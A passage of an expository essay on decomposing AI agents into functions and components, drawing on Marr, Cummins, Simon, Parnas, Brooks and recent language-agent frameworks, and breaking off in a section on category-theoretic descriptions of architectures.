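# Breaking an agent into its smallest functional units, and matching those units to real parts

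## What is the difference between an agent's functions and its parts?

Functional decomposition explains what a complex system does by dividing its work into simpler jobs and describing how those jobs fit together. Engineers decompose machines, psychologists decompose memory and perception, and artificial intelligence researchers decompose agents. An agent is a system that takes in information about its environment and acts on that environment, usually in pursuit of a goal. The textbook section *Agent Design Space* places thermostats at one end of the range of agents and companies at the other. A decomposition of an agent typically lists jobs such as planning, remembering and checking. The agent's parts are things one could point to, such as programs, files and numerical weights. The jobs may not correspond to the parts, and there may be no smallest jobs.

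For example, a user might ask a small question-answering agent when a certain bridge opened and who designed it. The agent writes a short plan (find a page about the bridge, read off the date, then the designer), searches the web, checks its draft answer against the page it found, and stops by giving the user the answer. The agent consists of a large language model (a neural network trained to continue text), a search program, a text file for notes, and perhaps a hundred lines of ordinary code. The code sends text to the model, runs the search program whenever the model's output contains a search request, and repeats.

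Planning, looking up, checking and stopping are functional roles. A functional role, or function, is what something contributes to the working of a larger system, described without saying what that thing is made of. The model, the search program, the file and the hundred lines are components, or identifiable parts of a real system. A component need not be a separate object. In *The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm*, Ulrich (1995) wrote about manufactured goods, but for most purposes he counted any distinct region of a product as a component, including a software subroutine. A group of artificial neurons or a set of weights in a neural network can be a component, and so can a single call to a language model. The component that carries out a role in a given system is the realiser of that role. If several components carry it out together, the realiser is the whole set.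 In the bridge agent, the search program is the realiser of looking up.

A module is a component that works largely on its own and exchanges little with the others. *Agent Design Space* calls a system modular to the extent that it divides into interacting pieces that one can understand separately. The search program qualifies as a module, since a programmer can test it with no model attached. The agent also plans, but it has no component dedicated to planning.

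People use the word "architecture" for both a diagram of roles and a diagram of components. A functional architecture of the bridge agent has an arrow from planning to looking up, while a component architecture of the same agent has arrows between the loop code and the model. Ulrich combines the two by defining an architecture as the arrangement of functions, the mapping from functions to components, and the interfaces between interacting components.

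### Marr's three levels

The best-known scheme for keeping such descriptions apart comes from David Marr (1982), a computational neuroscientist who studied vision. It has three levels, which later writers usually call computational, algorithmic and implementation. Marr explained them with a supermarket cash register. The computational level describes what the register does and why. It adds because shoppers expect certain things of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr noted that these conditions define addition uniquely. The algorithmic level describes how the register adds, including how it represents numbers and the procedure it uses to combine them, such as Arabic numerals and carrying. The implementation level describes the physical device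 that carries out the procedure. The same procedure can be carried out by different physical means, such as the register's transistors or a child with a pencil.

Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". Hardware runs some procedures more efficiently than others, but a wide choice remains at each level. A phenomenon may therefore need to be explained at one particular level. The afterimage that follows staring at a light bulb is mainly a matter of physical mechanism. The Necker cube is a line drawing that appears to flip between two orientations. Few people would accept an explanation of the flipping that left out the two interpretations of the drawing, however much detail it included about neurons.

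In the bridge agent, "planning" names a problem at the computational level, which is to find steps that lead from a given situation to a given goal. A particular way of finding them, such as working backwards from the goal or drafting a whole list and then repairing it, belongs to the algorithmic level. "A planner program" names something that carries out such a procedure, so it belongs at the implementation level, though somewhat awkwardly, because Marr had physical devices in mind. Later papers also count software as implementation. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) allows implementation to be physical or in software. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, gives Python code running on a MacBook as an example, though it objects that the implementation level lumps different things together. A program's text, considered apart from any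 machine, states an algorithm, which the program implements once it is installed and running.

An earlier version of the scheme suits software better. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) describes four levels, including one for particular mechanisms (adders, multipliers, memories) between the algorithm and the basic circuitry. A planner program would fit at that level, above the chips that run it.

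The three levels are descriptions of the whole cash register, not parts of it. One can divide the problem into subproblems, the procedure into steps and the device into chips, and these divisions may not line up. One can therefore also state a functional role at more than one level. Checking might mean establishing whether the answer is right, by whatever method, or it might mean comparing each claim in the draft with the retrieved page. The second definition excludes realisers that the first allows, so people may disagree about whether an agent "really checks" only because they are defining checking at different levels.

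### How roles and components correspond

Ulrich's example was a cargo trailer with six functions, including connecting to the vehicle, protecting the cargo from the weather and suspending the structure. In one design, each function has its own component. A hitch connects the trailer to the vehicle, a box protects the cargo, and springs suspend the structure. In another design, the body has an upper and a lower half with slots cut into them, and the strips of material between the slots act as springs. Because these strips are part of the body, no one could remove the suspension separately.

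Roles and components can correspond in four ways, all of which the bridge agent can show.

| Correspondence | Example in the bridge agent |
|---|---|
| One role, one component | The search program does all the looking up and nothing else. |
| One role spread over several components | Stopping takes a model output that marks the answer as final, and a line of code that then ends the loop. |
| Several roles in one component | The language model writes the plan and also judges the draft answer. |
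| Many roles to many components | If checking also runs a fresh search, it shares the search program with looking up and the model with planning. |

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a working agent whose loop has six phases: set up the prompt and tools, assemble the conversation so far, call the model, route the model's output to either final delivery or a tool, collect the tool's result, and check whether the accumulated text is too long. The loop ends when the model outputs a delivery instead of an action. The model's output determines when to stop and the routing code ends the loop, so neither realises stopping by itself. None of the six phases is called "planning", and any planning this agent does presumably happens inside the model call.

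How functions map to components depends partly on how finely one divides the components. Ulrich observed that if every washer and screw is a component, then every function maps to many components and the distinction is useless. He proposed imagining the product in its smallest pieces and asking whether they can be grouped into subassemblies so that each function has exactly one. If they can, the mapping is one to one, however many screws there are. The mapping for the bridge agent also depends on what counts as a component. Planning and checking map to separate components if each call to the model is a component, but to the same one if the component is the model's weights.

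Saying that one role goes with several components is also ambiguous, because the components may work together, as in stopping, or any one of them may be enough. Biologists call the second case degeneracy. *Multistability and metastability*, a paper on coordination in the brain, gives the example of movement, where many different muscle configurations can produce the same outcome. It pairs degeneracy with multifunctionality, in which one anatomical structure plays several roles. The simulated nerve cells in *Degeneracy in the emergence of spike-triggered average of hippocampal pyramidal neurons* showed both, since several kinds of ion channel affected each measured function and each kind of channel affected several functions. The philosophical thesis of multiple realisability, that physically different kinds of thing can realise the same function, starts from cases where any one of several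 realisers would be enough.

### Assembled agents and trained networks

Many agents today, like the bridge agent, consist of a language model inside a scaffold. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies memory, tools, control flow and checks. Much of the recent literature calls it a harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness builds prompts, processes answers, calls external tools and keeps track of state without a person guiding each step. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) treats the loop as essential, because a system without one answers once and stops, which makes it a text generator rather than an agent.

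The people who write a scaffold name its components, but a named component is not always a separate piece of software. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, lists six components: an observation interface, a context manager (which selects the text that the model receives), a control loop, an action interface, a store for state and files, and a layer for verification and governance. The survey presents this list as a view of the implementation, which does not replace a functional definition of an agent. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) proposes eight components, including "context and memory" and "tool and action interfaces", and warns that they "name functions rather than required software modules". An implementation may combine two of them in one program or split one across several. A box labelled "verification" on a diagram is evidence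 that the designers wanted checking done, but finding out whether one separate piece of software does it requires looking at the code.

A trained network is different because nobody wrote or named its inner parts. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, contrast such networks with older AI systems, whose programmers wrote out the rules. A language model's procedures come from training, take the form of billions of weighted connections, and are not obviously localised anywhere in the network. In Marr's terms, this leaves a gap at the middle level, the algorithm, which nobody specified. Developers know the problem they trained the network on, predicting the next word or fragment of a word, because they set it, and anyone with access to the network can read every weight.

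Some agents are almost entirely a network. In a game-playing system, for example, a little code may pass each position to the network and carry out the move it returns. One form can also contain the other, because the model inside a scaffold is itself a trained network. In a component diagram of the bridge agent, most of the arrows lead to the model. The planning and judging happen inside the model, where the diagram shows no named parts.

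### Choosing the functions and finding what carries them out

The first of two problems is choosing the functions, which the system itself does not determine. Ulrich pointed out that one can describe a trailer by the single function of expanding cargo capacity or by his list of six, and that the longer list involves more assumptions, because a lighter-than-air craft could expand cargo capacity but could not transfer loads to the road. The lists of six and eight for the same sort of agent software suggest that agents leave at least as much room for choice. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* treats its own list as provisional and gives four grounds for revising it: an important control fits nowhere, independent researchers cannot apply the grouping consistently, two components prove indistinguishable in practice, or a smaller grouping covers the same things more clearly.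 In his 1976 paper, Marr judged that for vision, proposing the likely modules was harder than working out what each one computes, and he conceded that his own decomposition might not be exactly correct.

The next problem is finding what carries out each function (its realiser). In a scaffold, much of this can be done by reading the code. In a trained network, it takes experiments, and it is risky to assume in advance that each function has a single realiser that is the same everywhere. Neuroscientists have already met this difficulty. *Multiple brain activation patterns underlying successful visual short-term memory* questions the common assumption that most people show similar brain activity when they do the same task. It notes that studies have linked the rise in prefrontal activity with age to both better and worse performance in older adults. One possible reason is that different people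 do the task with different neural systems.

Both problems matter when something goes wrong. Suppose the bridge agent reports the wrong year. The plan may have left out a step, the search may have returned a page about another bridge, the check may have passed a bad draft, or the agent may have stopped too early. With a list of functions, an engineer can investigate these four possible causes separately. The list of realisers shows that one model both drafts the plan and judges the result, so the same weakness in the model can cause an error and keep the model from catching it.

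Some failures are not caused by a faulty part. In experiments from 2024 that Ku and colleagues report, GPT-4, a model released in 2023, counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 but 17% when it was 29. Their explanation, which is at Marr's computational level, is that a system trained to predict text does better when the right answer is a probable one, and 30 occurs more often than 29 in ordinary text. A search for a broken counting component would probably not have found one.

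Comparing agents also requires both the list of functions and the list of parts. Two agents may each have a verifier, but one verifier may be a fixed test in ordinary code and the other a second call to the model that wrote the answer. These agents share a function but use different parts for it, which affects how far one should trust the check. Two agents built on the same model may also differ in function because only one of them checks anything.

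The mapping between roles and components matters most when someone wants to change an agent. According to Ulrich, an architecture determines which functions a change to a given component will affect. Replacing the bridge agent's search program should change how it looks things up, while replacing its language model may change planning, checking and stopping together. Interfaces make these effects harder to predict. Ulrich called two components coupled if changing one requires changing the other for the whole to keep working. For example, if a new model writes its search requests in a slightly different format that the loop code does not recognise, the agent stops looking things up, even though the search program has not changed.

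## How is a complex capacity broken down into simpler functions?

A list of functions such as planning, looking up, checking and stopping explains an agent's behaviour only if one can say how those functions together produce it. Much of the later debate about such explanations starts from *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975), in which the philosopher Robert Cummins argued that a thing's function explains how the larger system manages to do something. The heart's pumping, for example, explains how the body moves food and oxygen around. Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel had earlier assumed that a thing's function explains why the thing is there, so that vertebrates have hearts because hearts circulate the blood. Cummins pointed out that circulation does not require a heart, since artificial pumps have kept vertebrates alive. Similarly, the left kidney has the function of removing waste, although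 the right kidney could normally do the work alone.

Artefacts are a partial exception. What a sundial's pointer does explains why it is there, because somebody put it there for that reason, and the same is true of the search program in the bridge agent. But a programmer's reason for including a part does not explain how the agent works, and the part may not do what the programmer intended. Cummins therefore set designers' intentions aside, and he listed complex computers among the things whose real functions may well differ from their intended ones.

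### Cummins's functional analysis

The thing to be explained is a capacity, which is something a system would do under the right conditions. Some capacities can be explained without dividing the system into subsystems. For example, we can explain why a cork released under water rises with a general law about buoyancy and the fact that cork is less dense than water. For more complicated capacities, Cummins described what he called the analytical strategy.

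To analyse the bridge agent, the analyst first names the capacity precisely enough to know when the agent has exercised it. Here, it is the capacity to answer a factual question with an answer that a page on the web supports. The analyst then lists simpler capacities. The agent can write down what it needs to find out, fetch pages that match a phrase, compare a draft with a page, and end the run. Finally, the analyst describes how these capacities are organised, which Cummins called the program. The agent plans, looks up each item, drafts an answer and compares the draft with the page. If they disagree, it searches again, and otherwise it stops. The analysis succeeds if exercising the simpler capacities in this order amounts to exercising the capacity named at the start. The order matters because an agent that ran its check before fetching any page would fail even though it had every capacity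 on the list.

Cummins used the example of an assembly line. A worker on the line can do many things, but the worker's function is whichever task helps explain the line's output. If the line makes several products, a skill that contributes nothing to one may be the worker's function for another.

His definition of a function generalises this. Let *s* be a system, *x* a part of it, and *A* an analysis of how *s* does some complex thing *C*. Then *x* has the function of doing *F* in *s*, relative to *A*, if and only if:

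- *x* can do *F* in *s*, and
- *A* adequately explains how *s* does *C*, and does so partly by citing *x*'s ability to do *F*.

The requirement that *x* can do *F* rules out some proposed functions. If the bridge agent's check passes every draft it receives, it does not have the function of catching errors, whatever its name in the code.

The simpler capacities need not belong to separate parts. Cummins described someone who knows nothing about cooking but bakes a cake by following a recipe. Stirring has a function in the recipe (it might keep the mixture from sticking to the pot), but the whole cook does it, not a stirring component inside the cook. For such cases, Cummins defined function slightly differently, assigning it to the activity rather than to a part. Atkinson (1998), in *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology*, keeps the term "functional analysis" for explanations that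 cite functionally defined components, and distinguishes it from capacity analysis and structural analysis. The distinction matters for the bridge agent because the whole agent may do the planning, as the cook does the stirring, rather than one part doing it, like a worker on the line.

A true analysis may still not be very useful. Cummins thought an analysis is more interesting as an explanation when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the one they explain, when they differ more from it in kind, and when more of the explanation depends on how they are organised. His best example comes from computer science, where a machine whose parts can only store ones and zeros can solve logic problems, and nearly all of the explanation lies in how the parts are organised. For the same reason, he found it plausible that a person and a machine might solve a problem in substantially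 the same way, while a bell and a synthesiser that make similar sounds probably have little in common.

### Sub-agents that become simpler

An old objection to this kind of explanation is that it assumes a homunculus, a little person inside the head. If people see because an inner observer looks at an inner picture, we still have to explain how the observer sees, and so on without end. In essays from the 1970s, Daniel Dennett replied that this regress is harmless if each homunculus is less capable than the whole it helps to explain. The explanation replaces the intelligent agent with a team of narrow specialists, then replaces each specialist with a team of still narrower ones, until the members only have to answer yes or no. A simple machine can do that, so nothing intelligent is left to explain.

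The bridge agent's check is an easy example if it only has to establish whether the year in the draft matches the year on the page. One sub-agent finds the two years and another compares them. Comparing two years means comparing four pairs of digits, and comparing two digits means comparing a few pairs of bits. A few transistors can compare two bits, and it would be odd to say that they understand dates.

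William Lycan developed the idea in the 1980s and concluded from it that there is no single level at which function ends and structure begins. If an agent consists of departments, the departments of smaller offices, and the offices of clerks, then a clerk is part of an office's structure. But "clerk" is also a job description, which makes it a functional role relative to the level below. Lycan thought the same held in biology, where calling something a "neuron" or a "cell" already partly describes what it does.

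Dennett's condition is a useful test of diagrams of AI agents. Suppose a diagram contains a box labelled "planner", and a call to a large language model realises it. The box is then nearly as capable as the whole agent, and the model could perhaps have answered the question about the bridge by itself. Such a diagram can explain what the search program and the loop add to the model, but how the model plans still has to be explained. Dennett's argument shows that it would not be circular to explain a complex capacity through a series of simpler ones, down to transistors or weights. It does not show that every complex capacity in a given system can be broken down this neatly.

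### Near-decomposability

Functional analysis divides up the work of a system, but it doesn't settle whether the pieces can be studied separately. Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, answered that question mathematically for one class of systems. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak compared with those within them, though not negligible.

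He illustrated this with a building that exchanges no heat with the outside. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room reaches a nearly uniform temperature after several hours, but the rooms may still differ greatly. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

The smallest interesting version has two rooms with two cubicles each. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the temperatures in one room and *x*₃ and *x*₄ those in the other. Heat flows at a rate of 1 per degree of difference between cubicles in the same room, and at a rate of 0.01 across each of the four links between cubicles in different rooms. The equation for the first cubicle is then

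d*x*₁/d*t* = (*x*₂ − *x*₁) + 0.01(*x*₃ − *x*₁) + 0.01(*x*₄ − *x*₁),

and the other three have the same form. Subtracting the equation for *x*₂ from this one gives

d(*x*₁ − *x*₂)/d*t* = −2.02(*x*₁ − *x*₂).

The 2.02 is twice the coupling inside the room plus twice the coupling across the wall. The difference between the two rooms' average temperatures, *D*, obeys

d*D*/d*t* = −0.04*D*,

where 0.04 is four times 0.01. Differences inside a room therefore die away about fifty times as fast as differences between rooms. With some arbitrary starting temperatures, the result is as follows.

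| Time | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | *x*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.00 | 16.00 | 12.00 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 19.69 | 19.55 | 10.42 | 10.35 |
| 100 | 15.09 | 15.09 | 14.91 | 14.91 |

Someone who treated the first room as sealed would predict 20.07 and 19.93 at time 2, both within 0.4 degrees of the right answer. By time 100, their predictions would be off by about five degrees. Predicting the later temperatures correctly requires knowing the other room's average temperature, but not the temperatures of its individual cubicles, since the equation for *D* does not include them. Each part therefore behaves almost as if it were alone over short periods, and only a summary of the other parts matters over long ones. One would hope to find the same pattern in an agent, though Simon proved nothing about minds with this example.

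Separability can make a problem vastly easier to solve. Simon imagined a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time, in about five hundred attempts. An engineer who can test an agent's search, memory and checking separately gains a similar advantage, provided the parts really are separate.

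Simon argued that complex natural systems should tend to be nearly decomposable. He compared two watchmakers, one who builds stable subassemblies and one who has to start the whole watch again after each interruption. On his assumptions, the second takes about four thousand times as long. Evolution should likewise favour forms that can develop from stable intermediate ones. Simon warned readers not to take the watchmaker figure seriously for biology, and he admitted that vanishingly few of all conceivable systems are nearly decomposable. Whether a system qualifies also depends on how small one requires the cross-links to be. His economic example needed an amendment because consumption has strong links to most other sectors. He also raised the possibility that the world looks hierarchical partly because we fail to understand the parts that are not.

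The equations above are also linear, so halving a temperature difference halves the flow of heat. *Simon on complexity* (2013) notes that non-linearity is a problem for near-decomposability. When effects are not proportional to their causes, a weak link can have a large effect. Software has many such links. The bridge agent's model may send the loop code thousands of words and one short marker that means "finished", and the marker determines whether the agent keeps running. The amount of traffic between two components is therefore a poor guide to how separable they are, and finding out usually takes an experiment.

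### A correct analysis can suggest the wrong components

Cummins used flow charts to explain what he meant by a program. In software engineering, David Parnas argued at about the same time that a flow chart is nearly always the wrong place to start when dividing a program into modules. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, used a small program that produces an index as his example. It reads lines of text, makes every version of each line that can be formed by moving words from the front to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order.

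The conventional way to split this program is by processing step. One module reads the input, one forms the shifted lines, one alphabetises them, one prints the result, and a master module runs the others in order. This split is a good account of how the program produces an index. In Parnas's alternative, each module hides a design decision from the rest. For example, only a line storage module contains the details of how the computer stores text, and every other module must call it to get characters.

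Parnas then considered five decisions that a programmer might later want to change.

| Decision that changes | Modules affected if each step is a module | Modules affected if each module hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Whether all lines stay in memory | All | Line storage |
| How the computer packs characters into memory | All | Line storage |
| Whether to index the shifted lines or store them in full | Shifting, alphabetising, output | Shifting |
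| When the alphabetising happens | Alphabetising, output | Alphabetising |

The conventional split works poorly because its modules depend on how the others arrange their data. An agent can have the same fault. If the parts that plan, look things up and check results all read a notes file directly, changing the file's format means changing all three. If they instead use one small program to read and write notes, only that program has to change.

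Parnas compared the two designs only by reasoning about them, for a program that a good programmer could write in a week or two, and he called his claim that the alternative was easier to understand a subjective judgement. The alternative could also run more slowly, because control passes between modules so often. To fix this, he proposed a tool that would merge the modules' code before the program runs, though the boundaries might then no longer be visible in the finished program. He noted that the two designs could even produce identical running programs. By "module" he meant an assignment of responsibility to programmers, which is different from a component that works largely on its own. The divisions that guided an agent's construction may likewise survive only in its source files and documentation, which would make them hard to recover from its running code.

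In papers from 1986 and 1991, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, divided robots by activity. Other designers commonly built one component for perceiving, one for reasoning about a model of the world, and one for acting. The lowest layer of Brooks's robot Allen kept it away from obstacles, a second layer made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. Each layer had its own connection from sensors to motors, and the robot could already do something useful with only its lowest layer. Allen still perceived and acted, but no component did all the perceiving, and the avoidance layer did some of both.

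Brooks called the usual scheme decomposition by function, though avoiding obstacles is also a function. He objected to using one particular set of functions as the plan for the components. *Hierarchical Control*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, also calls a chain from perception through reasoning to action a bad architecture. Slow reasoning about distant goals fits poorly with the quick reactions needed to avoid a collision, and there may be no description of the world that is independent of how the robot will use it.

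The textbook's alternative is a layered delivery robot. The top layer holds a list of named places to visit and turns each name into coordinates. The middle layer steers towards the coordinates, turning left whenever a whisker on the robot touches something, and reports back when the robot has arrived or run out of time. The bottom layer handles the steering and the sensors. Unlike Brooks's layers, the top and middle layers each deal with the world only through the layer below. The design also fits Parnas's advice, because the middle layer doesn't use the places' names, so the places could be renamed without changing it.

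### Does the analysis depend on the analyst?

Cummins's definition makes a function relative to a capacity that somebody wants to explain, so it can seem that anyone could find any function anywhere. Cummins tested this worry on the circulatory system. Every part of the system makes a noise, the noises combine, and the heart gives the combined noise its throb. The worry is that the heart would therefore have the function of making a throbbing sound. Similarly, if someone analysed the bridge agent's capacity to run up a bill, the function of checking would be to add the price of another model call.

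Cummins replied that such analyses explain very little. Small noises add up to a larger noise, and small charges to a larger charge, so the parts are not much simpler than the whole or different in kind from it, and their organisation explains hardly anything. He conceded that the difference between a real functional analysis and a pointless one is therefore a matter of degree, which he thought might be "philosophically disappointing". He also allowed that the heart's noise could have a function in the right setting, for instance in explaining some psychological response to its regular thumping.

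A thing's history might provide a firmer limit. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* agrees with Cummins that functional analysis explains a system's present capacities, but suggests that a constraint based on the item's origin could help with some of the difficulties. Cummins was sceptical of appeals to evolution. If flying stopped helping pigeons to survive as a species, biologists would still say that their wings enable them to fly. He also pointed to a structure that pumps out excess water in single-celled freshwater organisms. Marine species have it too, although they face the opposite problem, so what it does cannot explain why it is there.

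The objection does seem to show that an agent has no single correct list of functions independent of any question about it. But once someone has asked how the bridge agent produces supported answers, whether it can compare a draft with a page, and whether doing so contributes to the result, are matters of fact and not up to the analyst. Two analysts explaining different capacities can both be right, but if they give incompatible accounts of the same capacity in the same agent, at least one of them is wrong.

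### Is a functional analysis an unfinished description of a mechanism?

Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism. A mechanism, in their sense, is a set of parts whose organised activities produce something, and a sketch leaves out some facts about the parts. Filling in those facts turns the functional analysis into an ordinary mechanistic explanation. *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a blog post announcing their paper, concludes from this that psychology and neuroscience describe the same mechanisms. Barberis, in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, finds three claims in their position: that the two kinds of explanation are not distinct, that functional analysis belongs within mechanistic explanation, and that a functional analysis is unsatisfactory as it stands. One could accept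 the first claim without accepting the third.

Their main worry, a reasonable one, is that if nothing connects the simpler capacities to components, the analysis may describe how the system could work rather than how it does. Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation*, discusses Craver's distinction between "how-possibly" and "how-actually" models. A computer simulation of vision might reproduce some feature of human sight by comparing and joining symbols, even though nobody has shown that the visual system contains such symbols. Inspecting a model isn't enough to tell how realistic it is. The flow chart of the bridge agent has the same limitation, since it would look no different if the agent's model wrote a plan and then ignored it.

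The critics include Weiskopf, David Barrett and Lawrence Shapiro, who hold that a functional analysis can explain something without any information about the parts. Shapiro's example is a 1960s experiment by the psychologist Saul Sternberg, which Rumana (2025) describes in detail in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*. Participants saw a list of numbers and, after a delay, a test number, then pulled one of two levers to say whether it had been on the list. They took equally long either way. If they had stopped at a match, they should have been quicker on average when the number was on the list. Sternberg concluded that they checked the whole list every time before answering. Assuming that they compared one number at a time, this explains the response times without referring to neurons.

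Rumana responds by narrowing Piccinini and Craver's claim to the cases where it holds. She grants that it fails for general explanations of a type of behaviour, because the same functional pattern may recur in systems with different parts. It also fails for questions about why one thing happened rather than another, such as why a participant did not answer faster when the number was present, because a single functional fact can settle them. But an explanation of everything about a particular episode must cover every factor that made a difference, including facts about the parts.

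This distinction seems right, and it also applies to agents. Saying that the bridge agent compared its draft with the page may be enough to explain why it gave the right year instead of the wrong one it first drafted. But explaining why the comparison took nine seconds, or why it missed an error in the designer's name, requires knowing whether a fixed program or a model call made the comparison.

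*Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* objects that Piccinini and Craver defend a claim about what functional analyses are with considerations about what such analyses should be. Even if psychologists ought to look for the parts, an analysis that omits them might still be a different kind of explanation from one that includes them.

Rumana also offers a way to resist her own narrowed version of the claim. Sternberg's participants nearly always answered correctly, and a functional analysis has to explain how their answers came to meet the task's standard of correctness. On the view Rumana prefers, the instructions and the numbers on the page set that standard, not anything inside the participant. A functional analysis would then describe a match between the structure of the task and the workings of the participant, which no list of the participant's parts could supply. Philosophers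 who think a task is whatever a mechanism does, or evolved to do, will reject this, and Rumana defends only the conditional claim that the dispute depends on which view of tasks is right. Her preferred view is at least natural for the bridge agent, because the history of the bridge determines whether an answer is correct.

Everyone in this dispute can look at the parts. In *Functional Analysis and the Autonomy of Psychology*, Feest (2003) distinguishes using functional analysis to explain from using it to investigate. Feest argues that psychologists can use knowledge of the brain to identify functional components while their explanations remain independent of it. Similarly, an engineer might read the bridge agent's code, discover that its check compares only dates, and correct the functional analysis. The corrected analysis would apply to any other agent organised in the same way, even one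 that shares none of the code.

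## Which functions do existing descriptions of agents name?

Philosophers, psychologists and software engineers have all drawn up general lists of an agent's functions. The lists differ, as one would expect from lists meant to explain different capacities. Some differences are only in vocabulary, while others concern where one function ends and the next begins.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

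Belief-desire-intention models grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's work in the 1980s on how people make and keep plans. Computer scientists, including Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, turned his account into a way of programming agents. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are outcomes it favours, and intentions are the outcomes or plans it has committed to.

Bratman argued that an intention commits an agent in a way that even a strong desire does not. Someone may want to attend both a concert and a dinner on the same evening. Once they intend to go to the concert, they stop weighing it against the dinner, look for tickets, and rule out plans that clash with it. This commitment helps an agent that has little time to think, because the agent doesn't have to reopen every decision.

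A typical program of this type repeatedly updates its beliefs from new input, works out which desires it could now pursue, commits to some of them, and carries out the next step of a plan for each. It drops an intention once it has achieved the outcome or come to believe that it can't. Programmers usually write the plans in advance, so the agent chooses plans more often than it invents them.

### The Common Model of Cognition

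In 2017, John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom proposed a "standard model of the mind", now called the Common Model of Cognition. All three had worked on cognitive architectures, programs meant to reproduce the general organisation of human thought, and wanted to record what the field agreed on. Their model has five components: perception, action, working memory (what the agent is currently thinking about), declarative long-term memory (facts and events) and procedural memory (knowledge of what to do when).

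In the Common Model, procedural memory drives behavior by selecting one action at a time to suit the contents of working memory, roughly twenty times a second. The model deliberately has no planning component, so an agent plans by considering possible steps over many of these cycles. In Soar, an architecture that Laird helped create, procedural memory consists of rules, each with a condition and an action. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a thermostat that turns the furnace on if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off.

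Other researchers questioned whether the field had agreed on this much. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord challenged the standard of evidence for the claimed convergence. *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) offers a dozen elements of its own and gives three reasons why the comparison with the standard model of particle physics fails: psychology has no symmetry laws to make such a model predictive, researchers may not agree on which elements to include, and they have no conventional level of detail at which to list them. The last reason applies to every list here, so a list of five functions and a list of twelve may differ only in their level of detail.

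### Lists for agents built on language models

Sumers and colleagues adapted the older architectures to language models in a framework called CoALA. They had noticed that papers on language agents used different terms for similar processes, which made the agents hard to compare. CoALA describes an agent by its memories, its possible actions and how it chooses among them. Besides working memory, an agent may have episodic memory (its past experience), semantic memory (facts) and procedural memory (the model's weights and the agent's code).

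CoALA defines internal actions by the memory they read or change. Retrieval copies information from long-term memory into working memory. Reasoning reads working memory and writes its results back to it. Learning writes to long-term memory. Grounding covers every exchange with the outside world. In each cycle, the agent uses retrieval and reasoning to propose actions, evaluate them and select one, which it then carries out.

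This vocabulary shows how real agents differ. SayCan, which controls a kitchen robot, scores 551 fixed skills and has no internal actions. ReAct reasons once and then acts, without comparing alternatives. Voyager, which plays Minecraft, stores the programs it writes as new skills. Tree of Thoughts proposes, evaluates and selects among lines of reasoning, but its only external action is to submit an answer. The bridge agent is closest to ReAct.

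A more recent list comes from Dao, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Design Patterns*, who wanted to find and repair recurring faults in agents. They divide an agent into five subsystems:

- perception and grounding, which turns raw input into structured percepts;
- reasoning and world model, which maintains a picture of the world and produces plans;
- action execution, which carries the plans out;
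- learning and adaptation, which uses feedback to update the agent's knowledge and strategy;
- inter-agent communication, which is optional.

Dao and colleagues present these subsystems as derived from systems theory, unlike catalogues that collect features from existing agents. However, they had already sorted the known problems of agents into five classes, including execution, learning and collaboration, and the subsystems resemble those classes. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the list comes from the theory rather than from the sorting.

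In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) argue that a list of functions is not enough to identify a design. They cross seven functions (perception, memory, reasoning, action, reflection, collaboration and governance) with six ways of organising the work (a chain of steps, a branching route, parallel work, a coordinator with workers, a loop, and a hierarchy). The two axes correspond roughly to functional and component architecture.

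Huang and Zhou's best argument for having both axes is that neither determines the other. A loop, for example, can record past failures, test hypotheses, or repair an output until it passes a test, and reasoning can follow a chain, a route, parallel branches or a loop. These examples don't show that the axes are fully independent, and Huang and Zhou acknowledge that governance tends towards routes and hierarchies.

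Filling in the table also took a lot of judgement. Of its 42 cells, 28 are filled, with exactly four patterns for each function. Between March and May 2026, Huang and Zhou moved one pattern, in which a critic reviews a draft, from the loop column to the chain column because real systems usually stop after one or two rounds. They also give a manager delegating to specialists as an example of the coordinator arrangement, but list it under hierarchy in their table.

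### A mathematical language for architectures

de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026), in *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, take a different approach. They don't propose one list for all agents, but a language in which anyone can state the list for a given kind of agent and compare it with others. The language comes from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them. Here the objects are kinds of information, and the arrows are operations that turn one kind into another. One operation can follow another only if the output of the first is a suitable input for the second.

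Their simplest example is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. It has three basic operations, where ⊗ joins two inputs:

- policy: state ⊗ parameters → action
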